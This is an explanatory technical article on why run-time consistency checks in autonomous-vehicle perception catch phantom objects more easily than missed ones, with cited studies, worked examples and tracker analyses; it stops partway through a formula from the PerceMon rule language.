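# Why consistency checks catch phantom objects more easily than missed ones

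## Detections, tracks and the two kinds of error

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle or mobile robot that turns sensor readings into a description of the surrounding objects, including their positions, sizes and speeds. It can report an object that does not exist, called a phantom object, or leave out one that does, called a missed object. No perception system is free of either error, so engineers often add a monitor, a second component that raises an alarm when the output looks wrong. Many monitors check for inconsistencies. For example, a reported car is probably an error if it jumps ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second, or if it stands where a laser scanner measures open road. Such checks catch phantom objects much more easily than missed ones, although missing a pedestrian is usually worse than reporting one that does not exist.

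### From the sensors to the planner

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour. The car has cameras, lidar and radar, and each measures something different about her.

A camera captures colour, shape and texture, often well enough to tell a person from a post. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the geometry of the image, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Darkness, glare and bad weather also degrade the image. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of accurately positioned points in three dimensions, but gives little information about what the points belong to. Radar uses radio waves. Its points are sparser than lidar's and trace outlines poorly, but according to *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied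 AI* (2025), it keeps working in bad weather and measures an object's velocity directly.

The cars that recorded *nuScenes*, a widely used public collection of 1,000 driving scenes in Boston and Singapore, carried lidar accurate to 2 centimetres at ranges up to 70 metres (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Their radars reached 250 metres and measured speed to within 0.1 kilometres an hour.

If a van is parked between the car and the woman, the camera records only the van. The lidar beams stop at the van's side, leaving an area without returns behind it, called a lidar shadow. Radio waves cannot pass through a large solid object either, as *Sensing Hidden Vehicles by Exploiting Multi-Path V2V Transmission* (2018) notes, but they bounce off walls and parked cars and bend around edges, so a few may reach her and come back. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2019) demonstrated that automotive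 radar can detect and track hidden moving objects this way. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) applied the idea to people who emerge from between parked cars. The readings are sparse and distorted, and the software must first work out which surface the signal bounced off. If it treats a reflected signal as a direct one, it puts the pedestrian in the wrong place. Reflections are also a familiar source of phantom objects. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) describes ghost objects produced by echoes from a cyclist near a reflective wall.

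The readings go to the primary detector, usually a neural network, which outputs bounding boxes. These are rectangles in a camera image or, in three dimensions, cuboids with a position, size and heading. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Networks tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and discards its near-duplicates. Only boxes that score above a confidence threshold then count as predictions (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023, *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*). If the woman's box scores 0.42 and the threshold is 0.5, the system does not report her, although the detector produced a box in the right place. In a worse case, the detector produces no box at all. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) note in *TRIM* that this is a problem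 for monitors that rely on low confidence as a warning sign, because a missed object may leave no candidate box with a score to check.

Lowering the threshold lets through more real pedestrians but also more phantom objects. Engineers usually tune it on data that resemble the training data, and the setting may not work as well on other data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues tuned thresholds on familiar images and then ran the detector on a different driving dataset, where most of its errors were missed objects.

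The detections that pass the threshold form the object list. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes such a list as the classes, positions and orientations of the detected objects; planners also need size and speed. Some newer systems train the whole path from sensors to steering as one network. The driverless-taxi operator Waymo trains its model this way but still has it output explicit objects, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives safety validation during driving as one reason.

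A single frame shows where the woman is but says little about where she is heading, unless radar has caught her speed. A tracker fills this in by linking detections from successive frames into a track. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, set out the usual loop:

1. Keep the detections that score above the threshold.
2. Predict where each existing track should be now, typically with a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that here assumes constant velocity.
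3. Measure how much each predicted box overlaps each new detection, and pair them so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.
4. Extend each paired track with its detection and correct its estimated position and velocity.
5. Start a tentative track from any unpaired detection with a high score, and confirm it only after a minimum number of frames.
6. Carry an unpaired track forward on prediction alone for a set number of frames, then delete it.

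The woman's first detection opens a tentative track, and a few frames later she has a confirmed track with a speed and a direction. The confirmation rule exists to keep out one-frame phantom objects, but it also delays the first confirmed report of a real person.

The planner takes the tracked objects, predicts their movement and picks a trajectory, which the control software turns into steering and braking. Some vehicles also check the trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. However, checks on planning generally need perception output too. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) notes this about several published methods. For example, a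 safe-distance rule cannot keep the car clear of a person whose position it never receives.

### Counting the errors

To count a detector's errors, someone has to know what was really there. Researchers record drives, and annotators label the objects in the recordings. These labels are the ground truth, and a program matches them with the detector's reports.

Reported boxes never fit labelled ones exactly, so pairing them requires a rule. For camera images the common measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count a match when this exceeds 0.5. On the ground plane this measure is too strict for pedestrians. If a person's box covers 60 by 60 centimetres and the detector reports a box of the same size 60 centimetres to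 one side, the overlap is zero, though the report is accurate enough to brake for. Caesar and colleagues therefore matched by the distance between box centres, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The displaced box counts as a match at every limit except 0.5 metres.

Once the pairing is done, a reported box without a partner is a phantom object (in the research literature, a false positive) and a labelled object without a partner is a missed object (a false negative). Two ratios summarise the result. Precision is the share of reports that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that have a matching report. An invented example with 50 real pedestrians shows how both move with the threshold:

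| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians reported | 54 | 41 |
| Reports that match a real pedestrian | 45 | 40 |
| Phantom objects | 9 | 1 |
| Missed objects | 5 | 10 |
| Precision | 45/54 = 83% | 40/41 = 98% |
| Recall | 45/50 = 90% | 40/50 = 80% |

There is no row for places that the detector correctly left empty. Ceccarelli and Montecchi explain that the number of boxes a detector should not report is infinite.

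A results table can count a pedestrian as missed even when the vehicle had some information about her. If the detector places her five metres from her true position, the scoring program records one phantom object and one missed object, as Buerkle and colleagues note for large position errors. The same happens if it labels her a cyclist, because a detection must also match in class. Misses can also go uncounted, because the nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A woman completely hidden behind a van, with no radar echo either, would not appear in the count. For each labelled object, the dataset records a visibility level, which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains is a measure of how much of the object the cameras can see.

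Even partial hiding makes detectors miss many more pedestrians. Feifel and colleagues list nine pedestrian detectors, published between 2018 and 2022, with results for both easy and heavily hidden pedestrians. The miss rate (one minus recall) was 8.7 to 11.0 percent for people at least 65 percent visible and 32.6 to 53.3 percent for people less visible than that. Each miss rate is an average over threshold settings that allow 0.01 to 1 false positives per image.

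Misses are not rare in driving data either. Yatbaz and colleagues ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 nuScenes test frames and checked only the corridor ahead of the car, which was 50 metres long and extended 5.5 metres to each side. In 918 frames, or 15.25 percent, at least one road user had no matching report within 3 metres, even though they set the threshold as low as 0.1. They tested one detector with a single 32-beam lidar, and a vehicle with a full set of sensors should do better. The count includes badly placed reports as well as complete omissions.

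The two errors have different consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give an example of each from recorded drives. In the first, a tracker followed a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. They calculated that braking for it would have reduced the car's speed by a total of 7.2 metres per second, when the car was moving at only about 8. In the second, the perception system failed to report a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding that vehicle would have required braking of up to 2.4 metres per second squared, which is well short of an emergency stop, but only a driver or system with some other way of knowing about the vehicle would have braked.

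Misses matter even more when the objects are pedestrians and cyclists. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, judge a miss worse than a spurious report, and so treat recall as the more critical figure. But when they moved car-trained detectors to a low-mounted lidar on a bicycle, the ones that favoured recall reported poles and vegetation as pedestrians.

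Most errors of either kind matter little, however. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors that Kaul and colleagues scored fell below their criticality thresholds. It therefore helps to single out the safety-relevant miss, which is a missed object that could change what the vehicle must do to avoid harm.

### What a monitor has to work with

All of this counting happens afterwards, on recordings that people have labelled, and a car in traffic has no such labels. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) defines run-time monitoring as checking a robot's performance during deployment, where ground truth is unavailable. An alarm from such a monitor can hand control to a simpler but safer system or to a human operator, or put the machine into a fail-safe mode.

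A monitor has no ground truth to compare perception output against. A consistency check instead tests whether the output agrees with something else available on board, and there are three main candidates for this comparison.

The first is the earlier output. If a track has followed the woman for two seconds and the next object list does not contain her, the list is inconsistent with the track.

Consistency checks can also use physical limits. Buerkle and colleagues use an object's reported speed and heading at two moments to calculate its acceleration and turn rate, and flag the object if either is physically unrealistic. They also predict its next position and flag it if the reported position is too far from the prediction. They aim to catch errors large enough to matter, which they put at roughly 1 metre in position or 3 metres per second in speed.

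A monitor can also compare a detector's output with data from a different sensor or algorithm. Aslam and colleagues run several perception models side by side and compare their object lists; a model that deviates too far from the others is excluded from the vote. Buerkle and colleagues compare the object list with raw lidar points sorted into an occupancy grid, a map of cells that each hold a probability of containing something. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) proposes that a robot use consistency across sensors and over space and time to collect examples of its own errors without human labelling, then train an error predictor on them. Yatbaz and colleagues built a different type of monitor, which uses the detector's internal activations instead of its output.

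Precision and recall also describe the monitor's own errors. Low precision means that many of its alarms are false, and false alarms make the vehicle slow down or stop unnecessarily. Low recall means that the monitor misses many perception errors. For missed objects, the relevant measure is coverage, the share for which the monitor raises an alarm. If the detector in the invented example misses five pedestrians and the monitor raises an alarm for two, coverage is 40 percent, and neither component has registered the other three.

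Researchers can calculate coverage, like recall, only after the drive, from labelled recordings. During the drive, the monitor has the object list, the list's history, some physical limits and any other measurements the vehicle takes. Which errors can it detect with those?

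## Why a phantom object can be tested and a missed object cannot

Each entry in an object list places an object at a particular location, so a monitor can check it against earlier lists, physical limits or another sensor. If the object does not exist, one of these checks may well fail. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the list has no entry for them, so the monitor has no position or speed to check.

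### Checking a reported object

The motion check that Buerkle and colleagues built uses nothing but the object list. For each object it takes the reported position (x, y), speed v and heading θ at two moments, 1 and 2, which lie a short interval Δt apart. It then does the following:

1. Work out how fast the object must have turned (ω) and accelerated (a) between the two reports:
   ω = (θ₂ − θ₁) / Δt
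   a = (v₂ − v₁) / Δt
2. Predict where the object should be at moment 2:
   x = x₁ + v₁Δt cos θ₁ + ½Δt² (a cos θ₁ − v₁ω sin θ₁)
   y = y₁ + v₁Δt sin θ₁ + ½Δt² (a sin θ₁ + v₁ω cos θ₁)
3. Raise an alarm if at least one of these conditions holds, where m is the margin of error of each quantity:
   - turning: |ω| − m(ω) > 90 degrees per 0.2 seconds
   - acceleration: a − m(a) > 7 m/s², or a + m(a) < −7 m/s²
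   - position: the distance between the predicted and the reported position is greater than their two margins of error added together

In step 2, the terms with v₁Δt give the distance covered at constant speed, and the terms with ½Δt² correct for acceleration and turning. The margins come from the known inaccuracy of the position, speed and heading measurements. They keep ordinary noise from setting off the alarm.

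Suppose a reported car is moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second and, a tenth of a second later, appears 10 metres to the left with the same speed and heading. Its turn rate and acceleration are both zero, so it passes the turn-rate and acceleration tests. But its predicted position is 1 metre further ahead, about 10 metres from its newly reported position. With the measurement errors that Buerkle and colleagues assume, the margins add up to less than half a metre, so the car fails the position test.

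The researchers tested the check in a driving simulator by adding errors to a list of real objects. It caught more than 95 percent of occasional position jumps larger than 0.4 metres, and brief speed errors above about 2 metres per second. It caught constant speed errors only above 6 metres per second. It did not catch a constant position offset at all, because an object that is always 2 metres too far away still moves smoothly. The researchers did not add phantom objects in these tests, so the results only suggest how the check would handle a phantom that jumps or flickers. They say a monitor needs a redundant sensor to verify phantom and missed objects in general, and they leave that to a separate comparison with lidar.

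Other filters compare a reported box with the training data. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one, and an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), gives the method in detail. The method divides the camera image into regions. For each class of object, it records from the training labels which regions such objects passed through over a few consecutive frames, and how large they were in each. During driving, the monitor looks up every reported object in this dictionary. It treats a pedestrian in a region where no training image had one as abnormal in location, and a car that is too big for its region as abnormal in size.

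The monitor also checks for class changes. A standard tracker links only detections of the same class, so if the detector labels a car as a van in the next frame, the tracker registers one object vanishing and another appearing. Chen and colleagues instead link the boxes by position, ignoring class, and then compare the classes. They tested both checks on KITTI, a public collection of German street scenes, and reported a success rate of 84 percent in filtering problematic detections.

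Filters like these can create missed objects. Real pedestrians sometimes appear in places where the training data had none, and the filter may delete a correct box because it is unusual. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) gives an example of a check with the same risk, which tests whether a reported pedestrian is somewhere sensible, such as a pavement, and not in the middle of a highway. People are rarely on highways, but the check could reject a real person whom the car must avoid.

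Some phantom objects pass all of these checks. A phantom parked car whose reported position stays fixed has no acceleration, no turn rate and no gap between prediction and report. A radar reflection of a cyclist in a flat wall moves exactly as fast as the cyclist. The phantom that a tracker followed for 19 seconds in the recordings of Kaul and colleagues must have been fairly steady too. But even these phantoms have reported positions, and a second sensor can measure there and find nothing.

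### Two roads with the same object list

Suppose two roads have the same parked cars, traffic and weather. On the first, the lane ahead is empty. On the second, a woman is crossing the lane, and the primary detector never reports her. The object lists from the two roads are then identical, frame by frame.

A monitor that reads only object lists gets the same input on both roads, so it must give the same verdict on both. If it raises an alarm for the woman, it also raises one for the empty lane. Adding randomness does not help. If the monitor raises an alarm at random in 10 percent of cases, it catches 10 percent of such misses and also stops the car on 10 percent of empty roads. For misses of this kind, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. Better software cannot separate the two rates, because the input does not contain the information needed to tell the roads apart.

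Roughly stated, one published rule for object detectors is that if the detector classes any object in the frame as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still class that object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. The rule applies only to objects the detector reports, so never reporting a cyclist does not violate it, and an empty list satisfies it automatically. The motion check and the dictionary of regions also start from a reported object.

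The argument still matters when the lists from the two roads are not exactly alike. Suppose 4 percent of missed pedestrians leave some mark in the list history that never occurs on an empty road, and the other 96 percent leave none. A monitor that allows itself false alarms on 1 percent of empty roads can then detect at most about 5 percent of the misses. In general, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, a statistical measure of how much the two situations differ in the histories they produce. A missed pedestrian can leave a mark if the detector reports her for a moment before losing her, or if another car on the list brakes or swerves around her when nothing on the list accounts for it.

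In *FuzzRisk*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024) also object that monitors that check only reported objects cannot look for misses. They give the monitor a second source of information. A separate network estimates the distance of every pixel in the camera image, and a simple program outlines whatever stands out as close to the car, without recognising what it is. The monitor compares these outlines with the detector's boxes and gives the worst possible score to any outline without a matching box.

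On nuScenes recordings, the resulting mismatch scores correlated with the detector's true errors at 0.65 for box overlap and 0.72 for distance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But with lenient matching, the second source found only 37 percent of the labelled objects, compared with 48 percent for the detector it was meant to check. With artificial snow added, it found 28 percent and the detector found 23 percent. Both sources also use the same camera, so a dirty lens would affect them together.

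### When every module misses the same object

Comparing two detectors only helps if at least one of them reports the object. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, treat each comparison between two modules as a test that passes or fails. Their test for missed and phantom objects counts how many objects each module reports in the area both cover, and fails if the counts differ. If the camera detector reports three objects and the lidar detector four, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which. If both miss the same pedestrian, the counts agree and the test passes.

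The number κ describes how much a set of tests can reveal. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault when there are at most κ faults. This holds exactly when no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same test results. Having no faults counts as one of these sets. The two roads are a special case of this rule. If every module misses the woman, every test passes, just as it does when the lane is empty and nothing is wrong.

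They applied the theory to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Its detectors for camera, lidar and radar each produce an object list, and a fusion module merges the three. That makes four modules and six possible pairs. For each pair there are three tests, which look for missing or extra objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. How many faults the 18 tests can pin down depends on how reliable they are:

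| What happens when a fault is present | Faults the tests can always identify |
|---|---|
| The test always fails, even if both modules are wrong | Up to 5 |
| The test fails if one module is wrong, but may pass if both are | Up to 3 |
| The test may pass whenever anything is wrong | None |

The bottom row describes the tests that are easiest to build in practice. These tests guarantee nothing, because a single fault may leave them all passing, as they would in a system without faults.

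Even a guarantee that covers three faults does not cover a miss shared by camera and lidar. The model assumes that a module is faulty whenever its output is, so each detector's miss counts as two faults and the shared miss counts as four. Suppose camera and lidar miss a pedestrian whom radar and fusion report. Camera and lidar agree with each other, radar and fusion agree with each other, and every comparison between the two pairs fails. The results are the same if the lane is empty and radar and fusion report a phantom pedestrian. The tests show that something is wrong, and braking would be sensible, but they do not show whether anyone is there.

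In one of their simulations, the alarm stops while the danger remains. A deer crosses the road in front of the car. The radar detects it and the camera detector does not, so the test fails and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car would need 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. For a few metres both the camera and the lidar detector miss it, so the tests pass again and the alarm stops, although the deer is closer than before. The alarm returns when the radar picks the deer up again. The researchers note that a better test would take into account that an animal outside the radar's view is probably still there.

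Comparing sensors can catch a missed object very well when another sensor does report it. In the 2021 paper, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone simulated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. Apollo's perception failed to detect the truck in 70 percent of the runs that included it, leading to 14 collisions. Their monitor would have prevented nearly all of them. Between 92 and 100 percent of its high-severity alarms, depending on the conditions, came before a collision. Rain produced the most unnecessary stops, because Apollo sometimes reported patches of wet road as obstacles.

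How often do two sensors miss the same object? Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found:

| | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
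| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |

The camera detector missed 57.9 percent of pedestrians overall, and the lidar detector missed 50.8 percent. If these misses were independent, about 29 percent of pedestrians would have gone undetected by both, but the actual figure is 37.1 percent. The dependence is stronger close to the car, where independence would give 2.9 percent and the actual figure is 5.2 percent. Some pedestrians are hard for both sensors to detect, for example because they are far away or partly hidden.

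The table also shows the limit of what comparing these two detectors can achieve. The camera detector found 27 percent of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed, so a monitor comparing the two could have caught at most that share of the misses. For all types of object within 10 metres, the limit is 67 percent. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Cao and colleagues required a reported box to overlap the labelled one by at least 0.3, and small position errors can push a pedestrian's box below this.

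Adding sensors reduces the problem only to the extent that they fail independently. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods often assume they do. The assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. It fails for software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, that corrupt the data before fusion.

### How much a missing report proves

A list without a pedestrian is still evidence that the road is clear, and usually good evidence. How good depends on the detector's miss rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pedestrian is in the lane ahead in 1 percent of situations. The detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians, and it reports a phantom pedestrian in 1 percent of empty lanes. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that someone is there although the list shows no one, where p is the share of situations with a pedestrian, q the miss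 rate and r the phantom rate:

P(pedestrian | no report) = p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The table gives the results for 100,000 situations. In the second column, fog raises the miss rate to 60 percent and everything else stays the same.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present and reported | 950 | 400 |
| Pedestrian present, not reported | 50 | 600 |
| Lane empty, phantom reported | 990 | 990 |
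| Lane empty, nothing reported | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Reports that are real | 950 of 1,940 (49%) | 400 of 1,390 (29%) |
| Cases without a report that hide a pedestrian | 50 of 98,060 (0.05%) | 600 of 98,610 (0.61%) |

In clear weather, there are only 1,940 reports and about half are wrong, so each one is worth checking. The 50 missed pedestrians are among 98,060 cases that all look the same in the object list. If a monitor raised an alarm in each of these cases, 1,960 out of every 1,961 alarms would be false.

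In fog, the chance that an empty list is missing a pedestrian is twelve times higher, but the list looks the same. Over a long drive, a monitor might detect that reports have fallen from 1,940 to 1,390. But fewer people may be out walking in fog, which would also reduce the number of reports.

If the vehicle can measure the fog, it has a good reason to slow down, because fog makes an empty list of detected objects less reliable. But the fog reading is the same whether or not a pedestrian is in the lane, so it can't reveal a particular miss. Information about conditions affects how much to trust the detector overall. Catching a particular miss requires a measurement that depends on whether the pedestrian is there.

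### Misses that no threshold recovers

If the detector gave the missed pedestrian a low score, a lower threshold would bring her back. This works for some misses, and Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured where it stops working. He ran two small detectors for camera-based fire alarms on 4,306 test images, kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and used half of the images to choose the threshold. To miss no more than 5 percent of fires, for example, he sorted the scores of images known to contain fire or smoke and set the threshold so that about 5 percent of them fell below it.

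The method met its targets, but false alarms rose steeply as the target tightened. With a target of 5 percent missed, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2 to 3.0 percent of images without fire or smoke. With a target of 1 percent, they did so on 6.7 to 21.9 percent. Part of the reason was that some images scored 0.00, meaning the detector had produced no box at all, even at a threshold of 0.001. One showed a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, another a faint plume in haze. Only a threshold that raises an alarm on every image would catch these. Sandireddy picked out the lowest-scoring images to show how the detectors fail, so these examples do not indicate how common such misses are.

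For other detectors, misses where the detector does not respond at all may be rare. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) describes a detector that finds drones with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. It missed 15,215 of 121,982 labelled drones, but only 2 percent of these misses, about 300, had no response. Most of the others were boxes that did not fit well enough around a target a few pixels wide. A monitor that reads low scores could use those boxes, but one that reads only the final object list could not, because the threshold has already removed them.

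People who check datasets for mistakes face the same imbalance. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels and called missing labels the hardest type to find. A person can find a badly placed box or a wrong class by checking the existing labels, but has to review the whole image to find a missing one.

One study tried to save effort by having two object detectors suggest people whom the annotators might have overlooked. In one comparison, the original labels had 330 missing or badly placed pedestrians, of which one detector found 186 and the other found 260. Under looser matching rules, up to 66 percent of the errors were still not found. The detectors were the main cause, since reviewers saw only the places that a detector had suggested. This is also a shared miss, in which the annotator and the detector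 overlook the same person.

Missing labels also leave some of a detector's misses uncounted. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a review of 600 KITTI images containing 5,908 objects. The original labels omitted 41.5 percent of these objects, and a corrected set still omitted 11.6 percent. KITTI deliberately leaves some areas unlabelled, which may explain part of the first figure. Even so, recall or coverage based on such labels is a poor measure of how well a detector finds the objects that are hardest to see, which are also the ones it is most likely to miss.

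### Where the two roads can differ

The argument fails as soon as the monitor has some input that differs between the empty road and the road with the missed pedestrian. Such a difference can come from:

- **Earlier sightings.** If the detector reported the woman a second ago, the second road has a track that ends in the middle of the lane. The dictionary of Chen and colleagues has a category for this, the "abnormal lost object", which disappears where no object in the training data did.
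- **Raw sensor data.** Laser pulses bounce off a person whether or not the detector recognises her. Buerkle and colleagues use this when they compare the lidar points with the object list.
- **Other viewpoints.** A sensor in a different position, on the same car, on another car or on a lamp post, may have a clear view of someone whom a parked van hides from the main sensors.
- **Blocked lines of sight.** A pedestrian stops laser beams and leaves a lidar shadow on the road behind her, even if no one has reported her. A van's shadow is the same whether or not someone is standing in it, so it shows only where an empty list means little.
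- **The detector's internals.** The network may respond differently to the two roads before it discards a weak candidate. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to predict missed people by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a large, general-purpose vision model.

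## What checks over time recover and what they lose

Earlier sightings are the easiest extra input to give a monitor, because the vehicle already has them. How much they help depends on whether and when the detector finds the woman in the lane. If it finds her and then loses her, her track ends in the middle of the road and a monitor can raise an alarm. If it finds her late, checks over time can at best shorten the delay between the first detection and the planner's response. If it never finds her, she has no track, and the checks get the same input as they would from an empty road. Yatbaz and colleagues call this kind of failure silent, because the planner gets no explicit sign that anyone is missing.

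### Starting a track

Many trackers confirm a track only when M of the last N frames contain a matching detection. Phantom objects often flicker, so few pass this test, but some real people fail it too. In an invented example, a phantom appears in a particular spot in 5 percent of frames. The detector finds a clearly visible pedestrian in 90 percent of frames and a half-hidden one in 50 percent, and each frame is independent of the others. The table gives the chance that the tracker confirms each within three frames.

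| Detections required | Flickering phantom | Visible pedestrian | Half-hidden pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 frames | 14.3% | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| 2 in 3 frames | 0.7% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| 3 in 3 frames | 0.01% | 72.9% | 12.5% |

The strictest rule removes almost every phantom of this kind, but it confirms the half-hidden pedestrian only one time in eight. Even a pedestrian whom the detector finds in every frame is confirmed only at the third detection. At ten frames per second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.7 metres in that time.

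Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, measured how long trackers take to establish a track. They gave the same pedestrian detections, recorded by a mobile robot on a university campus, to six open-source trackers and one of their own, PedRefTrack. They counted a track as established from the start of a full second of unbroken output, under one identity and in roughly the right place. Half a second after the first detection, between 39 and 56 percent of tracks were established, depending on the tracker. Confirmation rules explain only part of the delay, because a track that started promptly but broke within the second also counted as a failure. The delays were measured from the first detection, so they exclude any earlier time when the detector missed the person.

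Two of the trackers illustrate the trade-off between starting tracks quickly and precision. After 0.2 seconds, Fast-Poly had established 45.0 percent of tracks, while the more selective PedRefTrack had established 29.4 percent. By 0.4 seconds, both had established about 47 percent. PedRefTrack had slightly higher precision, at 41.3 percent against 39.8 percent.

Confirming an object over several frames works less well against phantoms that last. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a case in KITTI where a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a car to a lidar detector for several frames. The detector's confidence was only about 0.15 each time, but a simplified calculation that treats the detections as independent evidence puts the probability of a real car at 0.998 after four of them. The false detection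 disappeared only when the viewing angle changed.

A monitor could also read tentative tracks and slow the car when one lies in its path. This would recover some of the delay, but the car would also slow down for the phantoms that confirmation is meant to remove.

### Carrying a track and dropping it

A tracker can carry a confirmed pedestrian through missed frames on prediction alone, which engineers call coasting. The prediction gets worse with each missed frame. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second and stopped just as the detector lost her, she is 1.4 metres from her predicted position a second later. The tracker must drop the track at some point, because she may have left the road, and continuing the prediction would then create a phantom.

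Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested this on pedestrians who were detected continuously for at least half a second, then had a gap in detections, then were detected again. To pass, a tracker had to report the person throughout the gap, with the same identity and in the right place. In a separate test, they ignored the output during the gap and checked only whether the person had the same identity when detection resumed.

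| Tracker | Correct report throughout a 1-second gap | Same identity after a 1.5-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTrack | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| PedRefTrack | 37.0% | 69.8% |
| Fast-Poly | under 1% | 55.8% |
| CBMOT | under 1% | 41.9% |
| AB3DMOT, GNN-PMB, ELPTNet | under 1% | under 5% |

No tracker kept a correct report through even half of the one-second gaps. A version of PedRefTrack that received the true identities and movements did so for 86.8 percent, so better motion prediction would help a lot. Tuning also contributed to the losses, because the researchers set each tracker to maximise a general accuracy score and lengthened coasting only until that score began to fall.

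The test requires the predicted box to overlap the real one by at least 0.3. For a person measuring 60 by 60 centimetres on the ground, that allows a sideways error of about 32 centimetres. A prediction that is a metre off fails, although it might still justify braking.

A monitor can raise an alarm if it has a record that someone was there, even without an exact position. PedRefTrack keeps such a record separately from what it reports. When a person is no longer detected, it publishes predicted positions for 0.5 to 2 seconds, depending on how accurate its recent predictions for that person were. It then keeps the track hidden for up to 2.5 seconds if the person was moving, or up to 5 seconds if they were standing still. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a similar design, in which undetected tracks stay in a pool as tentative and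 can resume if the person reappears.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a case where the detector begins to miss a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and they calculate that five more lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the rate they use elsewhere in the case, the tracker keeps track of the car for 0.9 seconds, which leaves half a second before the crash.

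During those nine frames the car is still on the object list, but the tracker's records show that no new detection supports it. A monitor that reads those records can therefore raise an alarm before the car disappears from the list. Once the tracker has dropped the car, a monitor without its own record of the track receives the same input as it would on an empty road.

An alarm that goes off at the first missed frame would be useless. If a detector misses each object in 10 percent of frames at random, the alarm would go off about once a second for every tracked object. Waiting for three misses in a row reduces this to about once every two minutes per object and delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds. With twenty objects in view, the alarm would still go off about every six seconds, so the monitor has to be limited to objects near the vehicle's path.

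### Writing continuity as a rule

Engineers can write such a check as a formula and have a program evaluate it on every frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool for this. Its rule for consistent detections, in slightly simplified notation, is:

φ₁ = ∀ id₁ in the current frame: (P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁)) ⇒ ∃ id₂ in the previous frame: (id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7)

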